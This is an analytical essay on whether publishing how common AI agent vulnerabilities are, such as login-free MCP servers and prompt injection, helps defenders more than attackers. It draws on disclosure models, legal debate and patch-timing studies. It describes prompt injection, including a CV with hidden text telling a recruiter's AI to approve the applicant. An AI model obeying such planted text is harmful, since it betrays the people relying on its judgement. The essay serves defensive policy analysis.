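# Whether publishing data on how common AI agent vulnerabilities are helps defenders more than attackers

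## What prevalence data on AI agents is and who could use it

Prevalence data show what share of a population of computer systems has a given weakness. Researchers have long gathered them for websites and industrial equipment. They now also gather them for AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them act on files, accounts or other systems, and for the servers those agents rely on. Some researchers publish a single percentage, while others add search queries or testing software. The results are available both to people who want to repair the systems and to people who want to break into them. The question is whether publication speeds up repairs more than attacks.

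Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found that 3,233 of 7,973 live servers, or 40.55%, offered their tools to anyone who connected, without requiring a login. The servers used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. An attacker could infer that about two in five random attempts would succeed without a stolen password. A server's owner learns less, because the researchers withheld the servers' names. The owner knows that the mistake is common but still has to check their own machine. A vendor whose software ships with the login switched off might suspect that this default accounts for part of the total. A buyer could ask suppliers whether their servers require a login, but could not use the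 figure to rank them.

The people who maintain the standard can act on such a figure without knowing any server's address, since they can change the rules that new servers follow. It is hard to tell whether they do so because of a figure. Zhou and colleagues advised against dynamic client registration, which lets an unknown program sign itself up with a server's login system, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) project formally deprecated it on 28 July 2026. But the project's announcement does not mention the study, and the replacement was already the preferred method in the November 2025 version of the standard.

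### The basic terms

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency NIST, defines an AI agent as at least one generative AI model and the software that gives it tools to take a range of discretionary actions. An assistant that reads a user's email and books meetings is therefore an agent, while a chatbot that only answers questions is not.

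An MCP server is a program that offers tools, which are functions that an AI application can call. The Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation uses "server" for both programs on the user's own computer (local servers) and programs that many users reach over a network (remote servers). One server might offer a tool that takes a city and returns the weather, and another a tool that queries a company's database. A missing login is a much more serious problem for the database tool than for the weather tool.

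The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example by reading secrets, altering data or knocking out a service. An exploit is the code, text or procedure used to do this, and a patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability. The CVE Program keeps the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Each entry, usually called a CVE, has an identifier so that vendors, researchers and customers know they are discussing the same flaw.

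Prompt injection fits this vocabulary badly. It means placing text where an agent will read it so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the application. David C traces the problem to the way language models work. They predict the next piece of text from everything so far, with no built-in separation between the developer's instructions and the material to process. Developers can make an attack less likely and limit what a fooled agent can do, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix the weakness completely, so it is unclear how advice to wait for a patch before publishing would apply.

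### Three populations behind one percentage

Published percentages often pool systems that differ in who can repair them.

A hosted agent runs on its vendor's machines, and customers reach it through a website or an app. When the vendor changes the agent, every customer gets the change at once, often without noticing. Because customers have nothing to install, the vendor could fix a flaw and never mention it. But Microsoft Security Response Center's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) introduced CVEs for Microsoft's cloud services, and SecurityWeek reported that the policy applies even where users need to take no action. The CVE catalogue also has a label for flaws whose known affected products are all available only as fully hosted services, according to the CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024).

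When people run software themselves, as they do with local MCP servers, the vendor writes the patch and each user has to install it. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that users mostly get these servers from public package collections, and that the servers run with the user's own permissions and cannot be reached from remote networks. An internet-wide scan (an automated check of all or most public internet addresses) therefore misses them. Researchers can look for flaws in the published code instead, but they cannot tell from the code alone how many people run it.

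The third population consists of servers that are exposed to the public internet without a login but have nothing wrong in their code. Leaving off the login does not breach the draft Model Context Protocol authorization specification, which makes authorization optional, and the operator of a public weather service may well want open access. No vendor can patch such a server, so its owner has to change a setting or take it down. Under the CVE Program's rules, the organisations that assign CVEs should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but not well-documented changes that an authorized user made to the defaults. Real cases do not always fit this distinction clearly. For example, Zhou and colleagues obtained a CVE for a customer-records server that its operator had meant for internal use and had mistakenly left without a login.

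The mix of systems behind a prevalence figure affects how hard it is to bring the figure down. Suppose 400 of 1,000 systems have a weakness. If 300 of the 400 are copies of one hosted service, one company can cut the share from 40% to 10% with a single repair. If all 400 have separate owners, the same reduction requires 300 owners to each decide to fix their own system. The 40% figure would appeal equally to an attacker in both cases.

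### Five levels of detail

Publications also differ in how specific they are, and a single page can contain several levels of detail. In *MCP Servers on the Internet*, Censys, a company that scans the internet and lets users search the results, counted 12,520 reachable MCP services on 28 April 2026. It broke them down by protocol version, hosting provider and function, and linked the search query behind the number for each functional subcategory. Padilla went further in a different way by releasing Corvus, a program that tests MCP servers for ten classes of vulnerability.

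| Level | What the publication contains | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Overall figure | One share or total for a whole population | 40.55% of 7,973 servers need no login |
| Breakdown | Counts by product, version or function | Censys counted 687 services whose tools give control over the underlying system |
| Target list | Data that identify individual vulnerable systems | A spreadsheet with one server's address in each row |
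| Testing tool | Software that checks a chosen system for the weakness | Corvus, which contains 34 test modules |
| Working exploit | The attack itself, ready for use | A CV whose hidden text a named recruiting product is known to obey |

Each step down the table saves an attacker some work. With an overall figure, the attacker still has to find the servers, identify the open ones and work out what to do with them. A breakdown shows where to look first, a target list removes the search, and a testing tool removes the need for much of the skill. Each step also saves work for defenders, but which defenders benefit depends on what is published. A testing tool directly helps someone who wants to check whether their own server is safe. A target list does little for that person unless their server's address is on it, but a hosting company could use it to find and warn its customers.

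The levels also go out of date at different rates. Padilla confirmed 464 servers in one round of measurement and found that 41.6% of them had disappeared about three days later. About 190 entries on a target list from the first round would already have been out of date. A search query stays current because it returns whatever is online when somebody runs it. Publishing the query behind a count can therefore give attackers an up-to-date target list, even if the page prints no addresses.

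### How a percentage differs from a flaw report

A flaw report concerns a particular product. Under the CVE Program's rules, a record must name at least one affected product and, where known, the type or cause of the vulnerability. It should also list the fixed versions. The vendor's engineers can use this information to start on a repair, and attackers can sometimes use it to start on an exploit. A prevalence figure such as 40.55 is not enough to repair a server or break into one, but it is relevant to deciding whether an attack would be worth the trouble.

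A simple sum makes this concrete. If an attacker can reach *N* systems, a share *p* of them has the weakness, each success is worth *v* on average, and preparing and running the attack costs *D*, the expected profit is

*N* × *p* × *v* − *D*.

In a hypothetical attack on the 7,973 servers, each success is worth $1 and the whole attack costs $2,000. An attacker who believes that 4% of the servers are open would expect about 319 successes and a loss of about $1,680. If the attacker instead believes the published figure of 40.55%, they would expect about 3,233 successes and a profit of $1,233. The published percentage changes the attacker's decision without adding to their technical knowledge.

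The effect may be smaller than calculated, because attackers can estimate *p* for themselves. An attacker with a list of live servers can test 100 at random and will usually get within about ten percentage points of the true share. Checking for a missing login takes one automated request. Compiling the list takes more effort because MCP servers are not in predictable places. Although modern software can scan the entire older internet address space in under an hour, Padilla had to combine eleven sources to find them. For a weakness that takes skilled work to test, such as prompt injection against a well-defended hosted agent, estimating the success rate privately takes more work, so a published rate would save an attacker more effort.

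The value of a success, *v*, is also hard to estimate from a scan. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations without apparent sensitive data, though the customer-records server held more than 5,000 entries. Censys found a server that seemed to be leaking a company's production passwords and keys, but concluded that it was most likely a honeypot (a decoy that records attacks) or a fabricated test. An attacker who multiplied 3,233 by the value of a real customer database would greatly overestimate the potential gain, and an official who estimated the national damage that way would be wrong by the same factor.

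### What "helps defenders more" means

Publishing prevalence data helps defenders more than attackers if it leads to less total harm than keeping the data private would. The comparison has to include both the attacks that publication causes or brings forward and the attacks it prevents because owners or vendors fix vulnerabilities sooner.

Suppose attackers would break into 30 servers over the next year if the data stayed private. If the data is published, owners repair 12 of those servers in time, but the publicity leads attackers to break into 5 others, so the total falls from 30 to 23. Publication has helped if all the servers are equally important, but it has done harm if the 12 repaired servers only ran demonstrations and the 5 others held medical records. Timing also matters, because an intruder who gets in during March instead of September has six more months inside, even if the break-in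 would have happened anyway.

The benefits and harms of publication both depend on what people would have known without it. Publication adds few attacks if attackers already had the information, and few repairs if owners were about to learn of the problem anyway. Researchers who keep the data private can still write to the owners of vulnerable systems directly, so publication should get credit only for repairs beyond those that private messages would have produced. Nobody can observe the same servers both with and without publication, so the evidence has to come from comparisons. Formal models of disclosure help mainly by showing which quantities to compare.

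The case for publishing is strongest where no single company can fix the problem. Zhou and colleagues drew their candidates from two search engines for internet-connected systems, which attackers can use as well. The servers' owners are scattered, and a researcher may have only an address for many of them. Published figures can reach hosting companies, buyers and standards bodies, who can change the defaults for future servers. David C recalls that SQL injection, an older way of inserting malicious commands into website databases, became rare only after a decade of break-ins had led to better defaults. Advocates of publication can reasonably hope that measurements would create the same pressure with fewer break-ins. If prompt injection has no complete fix, a policy of withholding data until one arrives could last indefinitely.

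Those who would withhold the data can also argue from the same lack of a fix, since attackers who see a published success rate learn of an opportunity that stays open. They can add that attackers work faster than owners. One attacker can go after thousands of servers in a day, while each owner has to hear of the problem, recognise that it applies to them and find time to deal with it. Capable attackers could have collected the data themselves, but less capable ones might never have bothered. Researchers can also brief vendors and standards bodies in confidence and still publish later if that achieves nothing. They cannot take back a target list or a testing tool once others have copied it. In January 2026 NIST raised a version of this worry in a question to the public about the documentation that AI developers might pass on to companies building agents. It asked which disclosures could themselves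 create new vulnerabilities if they became mandatory or public.

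## Theories of when disclosure helps security

Computer security specialists often say that there is no security through obscurity, meaning that hiding how a system works will not protect it for long. The Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships" gave the opposite advice. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Peter Swire (2004), a law professor who had worked on computer security at the White House, asked when each saying is right. He distinguished four cases, based on how much publication will help attackers by showing them a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and how much it will help defenders by teaching them a fix or alerting more of them to the problem.

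| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military | Information sharing |

In the open source case, outsiders find and repair errors in published code, while attackers learn little they could not have found themselves. In the military case, an army that publishes a map of its minefields helps the enemy and gets nothing useful back. In the public domain case, the information is already so easy to find that publishing it again changes little. Information sharing is the difficult case, because disclosure helps both sides a lot. Banks that warn one another about a new attack try to get the benefit without the harm by sharing the warning only with people they trust.

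Different kinds of data about AI agents can fall into different cases. The finding that about two in five live MCP servers need no login is close to public domain, since anyone able to test a sample of servers could discover it. A list of those servers' addresses belongs under information sharing, because it would help attackers but also help hosting companies warn their customers.

### Cheap, repeated attacks

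Swire thought computers differ from forts mainly in how often an attacker can try. Suppose twelve paths lead to a fort and eleven of them hide a pit. A lone raider has one chance in twelve of choosing the safe path, so the secret protects the fort well. If raiders could climb out unhurt, try again and tell their friends, they would know the safe path after eleven falls at most. Attackers can probe firewalls, mass-market software and encryption algorithms in this way, with little effort or risk. In *RE: Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004), Swire argued that secrecy protects less when there are more attacks, when attackers learn more from each one, and when they share more of what they learn.

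A missing login is extremely easy to find, because a single automated request reveals it. Passwords are at the other extreme, since a good one has too many possible values for an attacker to try them all. Swire agreed that passwords should stay secret.

Secrecy fails against repeated attacks, but whether publication helps defenders depends, in Swire's account, on how they are organised. An army knows who its soldiers are and can order them to change a defence. Makers of mass-market software cannot reach all their users without also reaching attackers, and they cannot order anyone to install a fix. Owners of exposed MCP servers are much like those users. A hosted agent is closer to the army case, since its vendor can learn of a flaw privately and fix the agent for every customer.

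The case for openness assumes that publication gives attackers little help, improves the design of defences and spreads good defences to other people. Any of these assumptions can fail, and Swire did not think that openness was always better. An empirical study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, later found that attacks spread faster after full disclosure than after limited disclosure.

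When Swire posted a draft to the Full Disclosure mailing list, Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity objected to its comparison of physical and computer security. Aitel (2004), in *Re: New paper on Security and Obscurity*, argued that the two differ fundamentally. For example, people can tell whether someone stole their chair today but may not know whether someone broke into their computer. Aitel thought analogies with the physical world hid such differences and would do damage if they influenced the law.

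Aitel also wrote that researchers can run a program as many times as they need to, and Swire took this as agreement with the main point that the number of attacks matters. In *Re: Security & Obscurity* (2004), Aitel replied that Swire was mixing up two meanings of "attack": attacking a computer on a network and attacking a program. Researchers usually do the latter by studying their own copy, which they can run and reset as often as they like. Aitel named web applications as one of the few cases where they have to look for flaws in a program running on someone else's machine.

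Swire's point about repeated attempts still seems to hold for software that people can download, but hosted AI agents fall under Aitel's exception. Someone searching for a prompt injection that works on a hosted agent has to send each attempt to the vendor, who can record it, close the account or change the agent during the search. Weaknesses in a hosted agent may therefore stay secret for longer than weaknesses in a local MCP server, whose code anyone can study on their own computer.

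Barry Fitzgerald, another member of the list, pointed out that open source advocates ask for openness only about programs that people distribute, not about a company's private network. Swire called his criticism thoughtful. Fitzgerald's standard would require eventually publishing a flaw in a public MCP server package, but not the address of a company's misconfigured server.

The participants also disagreed about how quickly attackers find weaknesses on their own. Programmers had told Swire that finding them took considerable effort and expertise. Aitel replied that it could not be that hard, because most people who did it for a living earned somewhere between a petrol station attendant and a first-year lawyer. Adam Shostack noted in *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog) that attackers need only enough information to mount an attack, and that it is hard to know how well such information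 travels in underground markets. Defenders who assume that attackers will need weeks to learn something will make bad decisions if attackers need only a day.

### A model of disclosure deadlines

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled this uncertainty mathematically. A well-meaning researcher reports a flaw on day 0. A planner who acts in the public interest, such as the coordination centre CERT/CC, sets the protected period *T*, the number of days before the flaw becomes public. The vendor then chooses *τ*, the day it will release a patch. A faster patch costs the vendor more, and the vendor bears only a share *λ* of its users' losses. If *λ* is 0.1, the vendor loses 10 cents for every dollar its users lose. Attackers may also find the flaw on their own, and *F*(*x*) is the probability that they have done so by day *x*.

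Let *h*(*t*) be the harm that attackers do if they know about the flaw for *t* days before the patch arrives. When publication comes before the patch, the expected loss up to the patch is

*L* = ∫₀ᵀ *h*(*τ* − *x*) *f*(*x*) d*x* + [1 − *F*(*T*)] × *h*(*τ* − *T*),

where *f*(*x*) is the probability density that corresponds to *F*(*x*). The integral covers attackers who find the flaw by themselves on some day *x* before publication, which gives them *τ* − *x* days to use it. The rest of the formula covers attackers who learn of the flaw from the publication and have *τ* − *T* days. If the patch comes before the deadline, only the integral remains, and it runs from 0 to *τ*.

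To illustrate the formula with numbers that are not from the paper, suppose the harm equals the square of the number of days of exposure, and attackers are equally likely to find the flaw on any of the first 100 days.

| Policy | Day of patch | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the flaw secret | 80 | 80³ ÷ 300 | about 1,707 |
| Publish on day 45, and the vendor hurries | 50 | 416.25 + 0.55 × 5² | 430 |
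| Publish on day 45, and the vendor does not hurry | 80 | 1,563.75 + 0.55 × 35² | about 2,238 |

Publication cuts the loss by about three quarters if the vendor hurries to release a patch, and raises it by almost a third if the vendor keeps to its original schedule. The patch needs to come only a week earlier for publication to be worthwhile. If publication happens on day 45, any patch released by day 73 leaves users better off than secrecy and a patch on day 80.

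The vendor has a reason to respond because each day of delay adds more to the expected loss once attackers know about the flaw. In the example, waiting from day 80 to day 81 adds about 65 if the flaw is secret, and about 91 if it has been public since day 45. The vendor bears only its share *λ* of either amount. Suppose it originally chose day 80 to minimize its own costs, and each day it moves the patch forward costs it the same amount. The deadline alone would then bring the patch forward to about day 67, for an expected loss of about 1,230. To get a patch by day 50, publication would also have to roughly double the vendor's share of the losses, perhaps by making customers angry enough to leave.

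Arora, Telang and Xu found that vendors typically release patches later than would be best for society, since they ignore most of their users' losses. A social planner should therefore shorten the protected period before publication to make vendors hurry, and under some conditions the patch and the publication come out on the same day. In the model, a longer protected period does not always lead to a better patch, so the model only partly supports the objection vendors might raise that short deadlines lead to careless patches.

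The result also depends heavily on how likely attackers are to find the flaw without help. If they already know about it on day 0, they learn nothing from publication, and users are no worse off even if the vendor ignores the deadline. If they would never have found it, secrecy causes no loss, but publication on day 45 causes a loss of 25 if the vendor patches on day 50, or 1,225 if it patches on day 80. Aitel and Swire's argument about how hard it is to find flaws was in effect about *F*(*x*).

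Users can sometimes protect themselves before a patch exists, for example by switching off the affected feature. Suppose that 30% of users in the example apply a complete work-around on day 45, while the vendor still waits until day 80. The average expected loss is then about 1,657, slightly less than under secrecy, but the expected loss for the 70% who do nothing rises from 1,707 to 2,238. Arora, Telang and Xu found that the planner should shorten the protected period further when work-arounds are possible, and that work-arounds can raise the total cost because users who can apply them impose costs on those who cannot.

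When an MCP server is exposed by a setting rather than a flaw in its code, its owner only has to change that setting to fix it, so the benefit of publication depends on how many owners do so.

The model covers one known flaw with one responsible vendor, so it fits prevalence data only loosely. A percentage does not give attackers everything they need, so danger rises less on the day of publication than it does in the formula. Prevalence data may also put less pressure on vendors, because a figure that names no product is unlikely to make any particular vendor lose customers, so *λ* stays the same.

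### Publishing weaknesses that terrorists could use

Governments face a similar decision about whether to publish information on power stations, railways and other infrastructure. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) distinguished general information, which people can analyse to find unknown weaknesses, from target-specific information, which reveals known weaknesses at particular sites. A prevalence figure is usually closer to general information.

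General information helps both attackers and defenders find weaknesses faster. Attackers search until waiting for a better target is no longer worthwhile, partly because defenders keep removing targets. Releasing the information helps security if defenders find and fix weaknesses sufficiently faster than attackers find them. One of Shapiro and Siegel's examples is a 2005 analysis of a US border fingerprint system. Two researchers used published data on the accuracy of fingerprint readers to identify a way past the system, and showed that taking more fingerprints from some travellers would make it work better. The government was adopting a version of their solution. Its managers had not considered the problem, so they would not have known which experts to consult in private.

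Shapiro and Siegel recommend publishing a particular site's weakness when attackers probably already know about it and publication would greatly improve the site's protection. For example, anyone can see that trains carry dangerous chemicals close to the US Capitol. But if airport tests routinely missed a certain explosive, an attacker would probably need substantial research to find out. A missing login is relatively easy to discover, like the trains, while finding an unusual prompt injection that works on a well-defended agent would probably take more research.

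Shapiro and Siegel also explain why private warnings may not be enough. The owner of a chemical plant expects to pay for repairs after an attack, but not for all the illness and lost business in the surrounding area, so the owner spends too little on protection. A vendor with a small *λ* patches too slowly for the same reason. When US regulators revised the threats that nuclear power plants had to defeat, they left out some weapons because the industry considered the defences too expensive. Public reports about weak protection at the plants later helped overcome the industry's resistance to stricter standards.

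Even so, their argument supports trying private warnings first when the information is about a specific target. Someone who has found a weak site knows whom to tell, but someone with general information may not know who could use it.

Officials may also keep secrets for reasons other than security. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 US homeland security officials, of whom 67% said secrecy had increased since 2000. Yet 60% thought the changes in information control had reduced safety from terrorism or made no difference to it. Of the officials surveyed, 53% thought a political backlash was very likely if they released information about a weakness and someone then attacked it. The researchers contacted former students of one training centre, 38% of whom responded, and asked for their opinions about safety, so the survey is better evidence of officials' motives than of the effects of secrecy.

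The terrorism model assumes that an attacker picks a single target, so protecting one site can shift the attack to another. This assumption does not fit computer attacks, because an attacker with automated tools can try every server on a list. Protecting one server is then less likely to endanger another, but an attacker with a list of 3,000 servers could break into all of them.

### From misuse of AI to flaws in AI agents

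In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics responded with two arguments from software security, that attackers could build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued that these arguments might hold for software but not for AI, and set out the factors that determine whether disclosure helps security.

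They call one of these factors counterfactual possession, which is whether attackers or defenders would have had the knowledge without the publication. Another is whether readers can understand and apply the knowledge. For defenders, it also matters whether an effective fix exists, how many people will work on finding one, and how hard the fix is to distribute. For example, in 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete fix was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing the locks in every building by hand. A software company, by contrast, can often send a patch to all its users over the internet.

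Attackers gain most from a publication when they are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle band of ability the Goldilocks zone. Its range depends on what researchers publish. Ready-made attack code extends it to people with almost no skill, while an insight that only a few experts could have had extends it to more skilled attackers.

Language models are probably changing which attackers benefit from publication. According to the security training company PentesterLab (2026), working out a flaw from its patch used to take time, skill and motivation, but increasingly takes only curiosity, a public code repository and access to a language model. Less skilled people can therefore use more of what researchers publish, but they can also discover more on their own, which makes publication matter less. It is hard to say which change matters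 more for a given weakness.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would. Their main reason was that misuse of AI often exploits ordinary human habits. For example, criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, which worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit no vendor can patch. Software to detect fake voices might require companies to monitor calls, and attackers can often train their systems to avoid detection.

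Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about people who use AI as a weapon, whereas prevalence data on agents concern attacks on the AI system itself. Their factors still apply, but their pessimistic conclusion does not carry over to every flaw. A missing login, like an ordinary software flaw, has a well-known and effective fix. The hard part, as with the locks, is getting many separate owners to apply it, although changing a setting is much cheaper than replacing hardware.

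Prompt injection is closer to the synthetic voice example. Agents are useful because they read and act on text from other people, which also makes them vulnerable. Developers may never remove this weakness completely, so publication may never lead to the permanent fix that makes disclosure attractive for ordinary software. It can still lead a vendor to limit what an agent may do without asking its user. The factors therefore support more caution about publishing attacks on agents than about publishing the share of servers without a login.

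Defenders can also differ in what they already know. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that large technology companies are often the most likely to discover an attack on their own services. The vendor of a hosted agent may already know how often attacks succeed. If so, publishing the data would mainly inform its customers, which could still improve security if they move to a safer product or demand changes.

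Shevlane and Dafoe recommend that researchers deciding whether to publish ask what decision they would want the whole field to follow. They reject the excuse, which researchers sometimes give, that somebody else will soon release the same thing. This advice is relevant to scans of AI agents because several groups can measure the same servers. If each group publishes a target list because it expects the others to, attackers get lists that perhaps no group would have released on its own.

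### Applying the factors to each level of detail

Publishing an overall figure probably helps defenders more than attackers when the weakness is common and easy to test for, because attackers could estimate the figure anyway and the people who maintain a standard can act on it. This is less clear for the success rate of a prompt injection against hosted agents, because that rate is harder for attackers to measure and changing default settings would not remove the weakness.

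Breaking the data down by product puts more pressure on vendors, because customers can see whose software is affected, but it also helps attackers choose which product to study. Publishing the breakdown is more likely to help defenders when the named vendor can repair the product centrally, and especially when the vendor has already ignored a private warning. If thousands of owners would each have to make the repair, naming the product helps attackers just as much but may lead to fewer repairs.

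Commercial interests can also affect the decision to publish. Swire (2006), in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, argues that the incentive to disclose depends on two largely separate questions, one about security and one about competition. A vendor with a poor result has a commercial reason to oppose publishing a breakdown of the data even if it would speed up repairs, while a company that sells protection has a commercial reason to publish it even if it would help attackers.

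The case for publication is weakest for target lists. These lists save less capable attackers from having to search for servers, while private messages to owners and hosting companies could give defenders most of the same benefit. The main argument for publishing a list is that owners may ignore private messages, but publication would also expose owners who never received one.

A testing tool is harder to judge because owners and attackers can both use it for the same task. It is most useful to defenders when it reports a problem they know how to fix. It helps attackers less if similar tools already exist or a language model can easily write one. Developers can also design the tool to favour defenders, for example by making it check only systems whose owner has proved control of them, although people with the source code could remove this restriction.

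Attackers can use a working exploit with almost no further effort. In the deadline model, they can begin as soon as it is public, so the delay between publication and repair matters most at this level of disclosure. Defenders can use an exploit to confirm that a patch works, which is a good reason to release it once most users have installed the patch. If the vendor can only partly block a prompt injection, there may never be a full patch to install. Researchers can then give the exploit to the vendor and publish a description of the weakness without the text of the attack.

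### Legal arguments against restricting publication

Even if a publication is likely to do harm, the law should not necessarily forbid it. In *The Price of Restricting Vulnerability Publications* (2005), Jennifer Granick, who then ran the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, opposed restrictions on who may receive information about a flaw, when researchers may publish it, and how much detail they may include.

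Granick saw no principled way to choose which trusted people should receive restricted information, since every business would want it, not only banks and power companies. Leaks would also give some outsiders an advantage over the rest. Delaying disclosure helps only if attackers do not already know about the flaw, which nobody can check. Delay becomes pointless once a patch is out, because attackers can study the patch. This last argument does not apply to a missing login, which has no patch to study.

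One dispute over how much detail to publish concerns exploit code. Steven Lipner, Microsoft's director of security, thought published exploit code would endanger many more people than would use it to protect themselves. Granick answered that defenders use the same code to test patches, adjust firewalls and teach programmers to avoid the underlying mistake. More than eighty security professionals and academics told the Council of Europe that they could not reliably distinguish criminals' software from tools used for legitimate testing.

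Code is also difficult for US courts because it both expresses ideas and performs tasks. When the State Department tried to stop Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, from posting an encryption program online, a federal district court held that the restriction violated the First Amendment. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, an appeals court upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from linking to a program for decrypting DVDs. The court reasoned that the law targeted what the program did, not the ideas it expressed. By that reasoning, a statistic on how common a vulnerability is should have stronger First Amendment protection than a testing tool or a working exploit.

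Granick's strongest practical objection is that unclear laws frighten honest researchers. Bret McDanel emailed a former employer's customers that its webmail service was insecure. Prosecutors argued that the emails had damaged the system, partly because the company had to spend money fixing the flaw, and McDanel served sixteen months in prison. The government abandoned that argument on appeal, and the court overturned the conviction. Such cases may discourage researchers from warning anyone, but the risk of being prosecuted for publishing a flaw doesn't affect criminals who keep it secret.

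The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, whose work Granick discusses, proposed that courts weigh the possible harm, the speaker's intent, the social value of the speech and how the speaker presents it. Granick doubted that courts could judge social value well in a field they did not know.

Researchers can also withhold information without being legally required to. Boyd (2011), in *Protecting Sensitive Information*, argued that scientists, journalists and the public should treat restraint as a civic duty in particularly sensitive areas, and that this does not require harsh legal limits on speech. Zhou and colleagues showed such restraint when they published the share of open servers but not the servers' names. But such restraint depends on each researcher's judgement, and anyone else who scans the same servers is still free to publish the list.

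## Software disclosure records: faster patches and earlier attacks

In the deadline model, the value of publication depends on how much sooner vendors patch a flaw once it is public, and on how soon attackers would have found it on their own. Researchers have estimated both from records of ordinary software flaws. Most of these records date from before 2018 and none concern AI agents, but they show how vendors and attackers behaved.

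### How much sooner vendors patch

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) combined records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus to study how quickly vendors release patches and whether disclosure makes them patch faster.

Some vendors had still not released a patch when the data ended, and leaving them out would have made vendors look faster than they were. The researchers included them by using a survival model, which estimates the chance that a vendor who has not yet patched a flaw will do so at a given moment. Disclosure made that chance nearly two and a half times as high.

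Suppose a vendor has a 1% chance of releasing its patch on any given day while the flaw is secret, so the average wait is 100 days. If disclosure raises the daily chance to 2.5%, the average wait falls to 40 days. The actual reduction depends on how long the vendor would have taken without disclosure.

Publishing immediately can increase losses even if it brings the patch forward by several weeks. With the deadline model's earlier invented numbers, a flaw kept secret until the vendor patches it on day 80 causes an expected loss of about 1,707. If a researcher publishes on day 0 and the vendor patches on day 45, the loss is 45², or 2,025, because every attacker has 45 days to use the flaw. A private warning with a deadline could avoid some of this loss if the vendor still patches quickly.

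Open source projects released patches faster than companies with closed code. Vendors patched severe flaws faster than minor ones, and flaws disclosed by CERT faster than those disclosed by others. They may take CERT, a well-known coordinator, more seriously than an unknown researcher, but CERT may also have chosen to publish the flaws that mattered most.

Customers and investors are a plausible source of the pressure. Telang and Wattal found that firms lost market value when flaws in their products became public, a result cited in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006). A vendor that loses money this way bears more of the cost of patching late.

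### Why the raw records point the other way

In a simple comparison, however, public flaws stayed unpatched for longer than flaws that only the vendor knew about. The comparison comes from the Shape of Code blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), which plotted data covering 2001 to 2003 that Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang had released.

The blog's explanation is that people who find a dangerous flaw tend to report it privately, and vendors fix dangerous flaws first. A made-up example shows how this can make public flaws look slower to patch even when publication speeds up patching. Suppose publication cuts the time to patch severe flaws from 30 days to 20, and minor flaws from 100 days to 80. If 90% of the private flaws are severe but only 20% of the public ones are, the average wait is 37 days for private flaws and 68 for public ones.

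The blogger used a survival model to separate the effect of publication from that of severity, while also controlling for year, vendor size and whether the code was open source. The blogger concluded that patches for private flaws took about 35% longer on average than patches for published ones. The difference was about 90% for minor flaws and 13% for severe ones. A plausible reason is that vendors already patch severe flaws almost as fast as they can.

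But the blogger seems to have read the model backwards. In a survival model of this kind, a positive coefficient normally means that the event, here the patch, comes sooner, and private disclosure has a positive coefficient. On that reading, vendors were about 35% more likely at any given moment to patch a privately disclosed flaw than a publicly disclosed one, which agrees with the raw curves. The model also fits the data poorly, with an R-squared of 0.148 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. The post illustrates the selection problem well, but it is weak evidence that publication speeds up patches.

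Accounting for severity would not remove every bias. A researcher may publish a flaw because the vendor has ignored it for months, in which case the slow response caused the publication. Another may keep quiet because the vendor has promised a patch next week. Both decisions make publication look less effective than it is. Publication would look more effective than it is if researchers tend to publish when they know a patch is nearly ready.

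Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found consistent results in another public dataset. It is reasonable to believe that publication led vendors to release patches sooner in the early 2000s, but the figure of two and a half times is much less certain than the direction of the effect, and the gain for severe flaws could be small.

### Attacks after publication

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang studied attacks, the other side of the trade-off. They recorded traffic to 14 honeypots in nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. The decoys had no legitimate users, so attacks were easy to tell from ordinary traffic. The researchers then matched the traffic to known attack patterns to find attacks on 328 flaws picked at random from a public database. They found attacks on only 44 of them.

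At any time, a flaw could be secret, published without a patch, or patched. The researchers estimated how attacks changed when a flaw moved from one state to another. They compared changes in attacks between groups of flaws, and also ran a regression that compared each flaw with itself over time.

| Change in the flaw's status | Comparison of groups | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Secret to published without a patch | +0.74 | +0.11 |
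| Published to patched | −0.48 | +0.17 |
| Secret to published with a patch | +0.25 | +0.28 |

*Change in attacks per decoy per day.*

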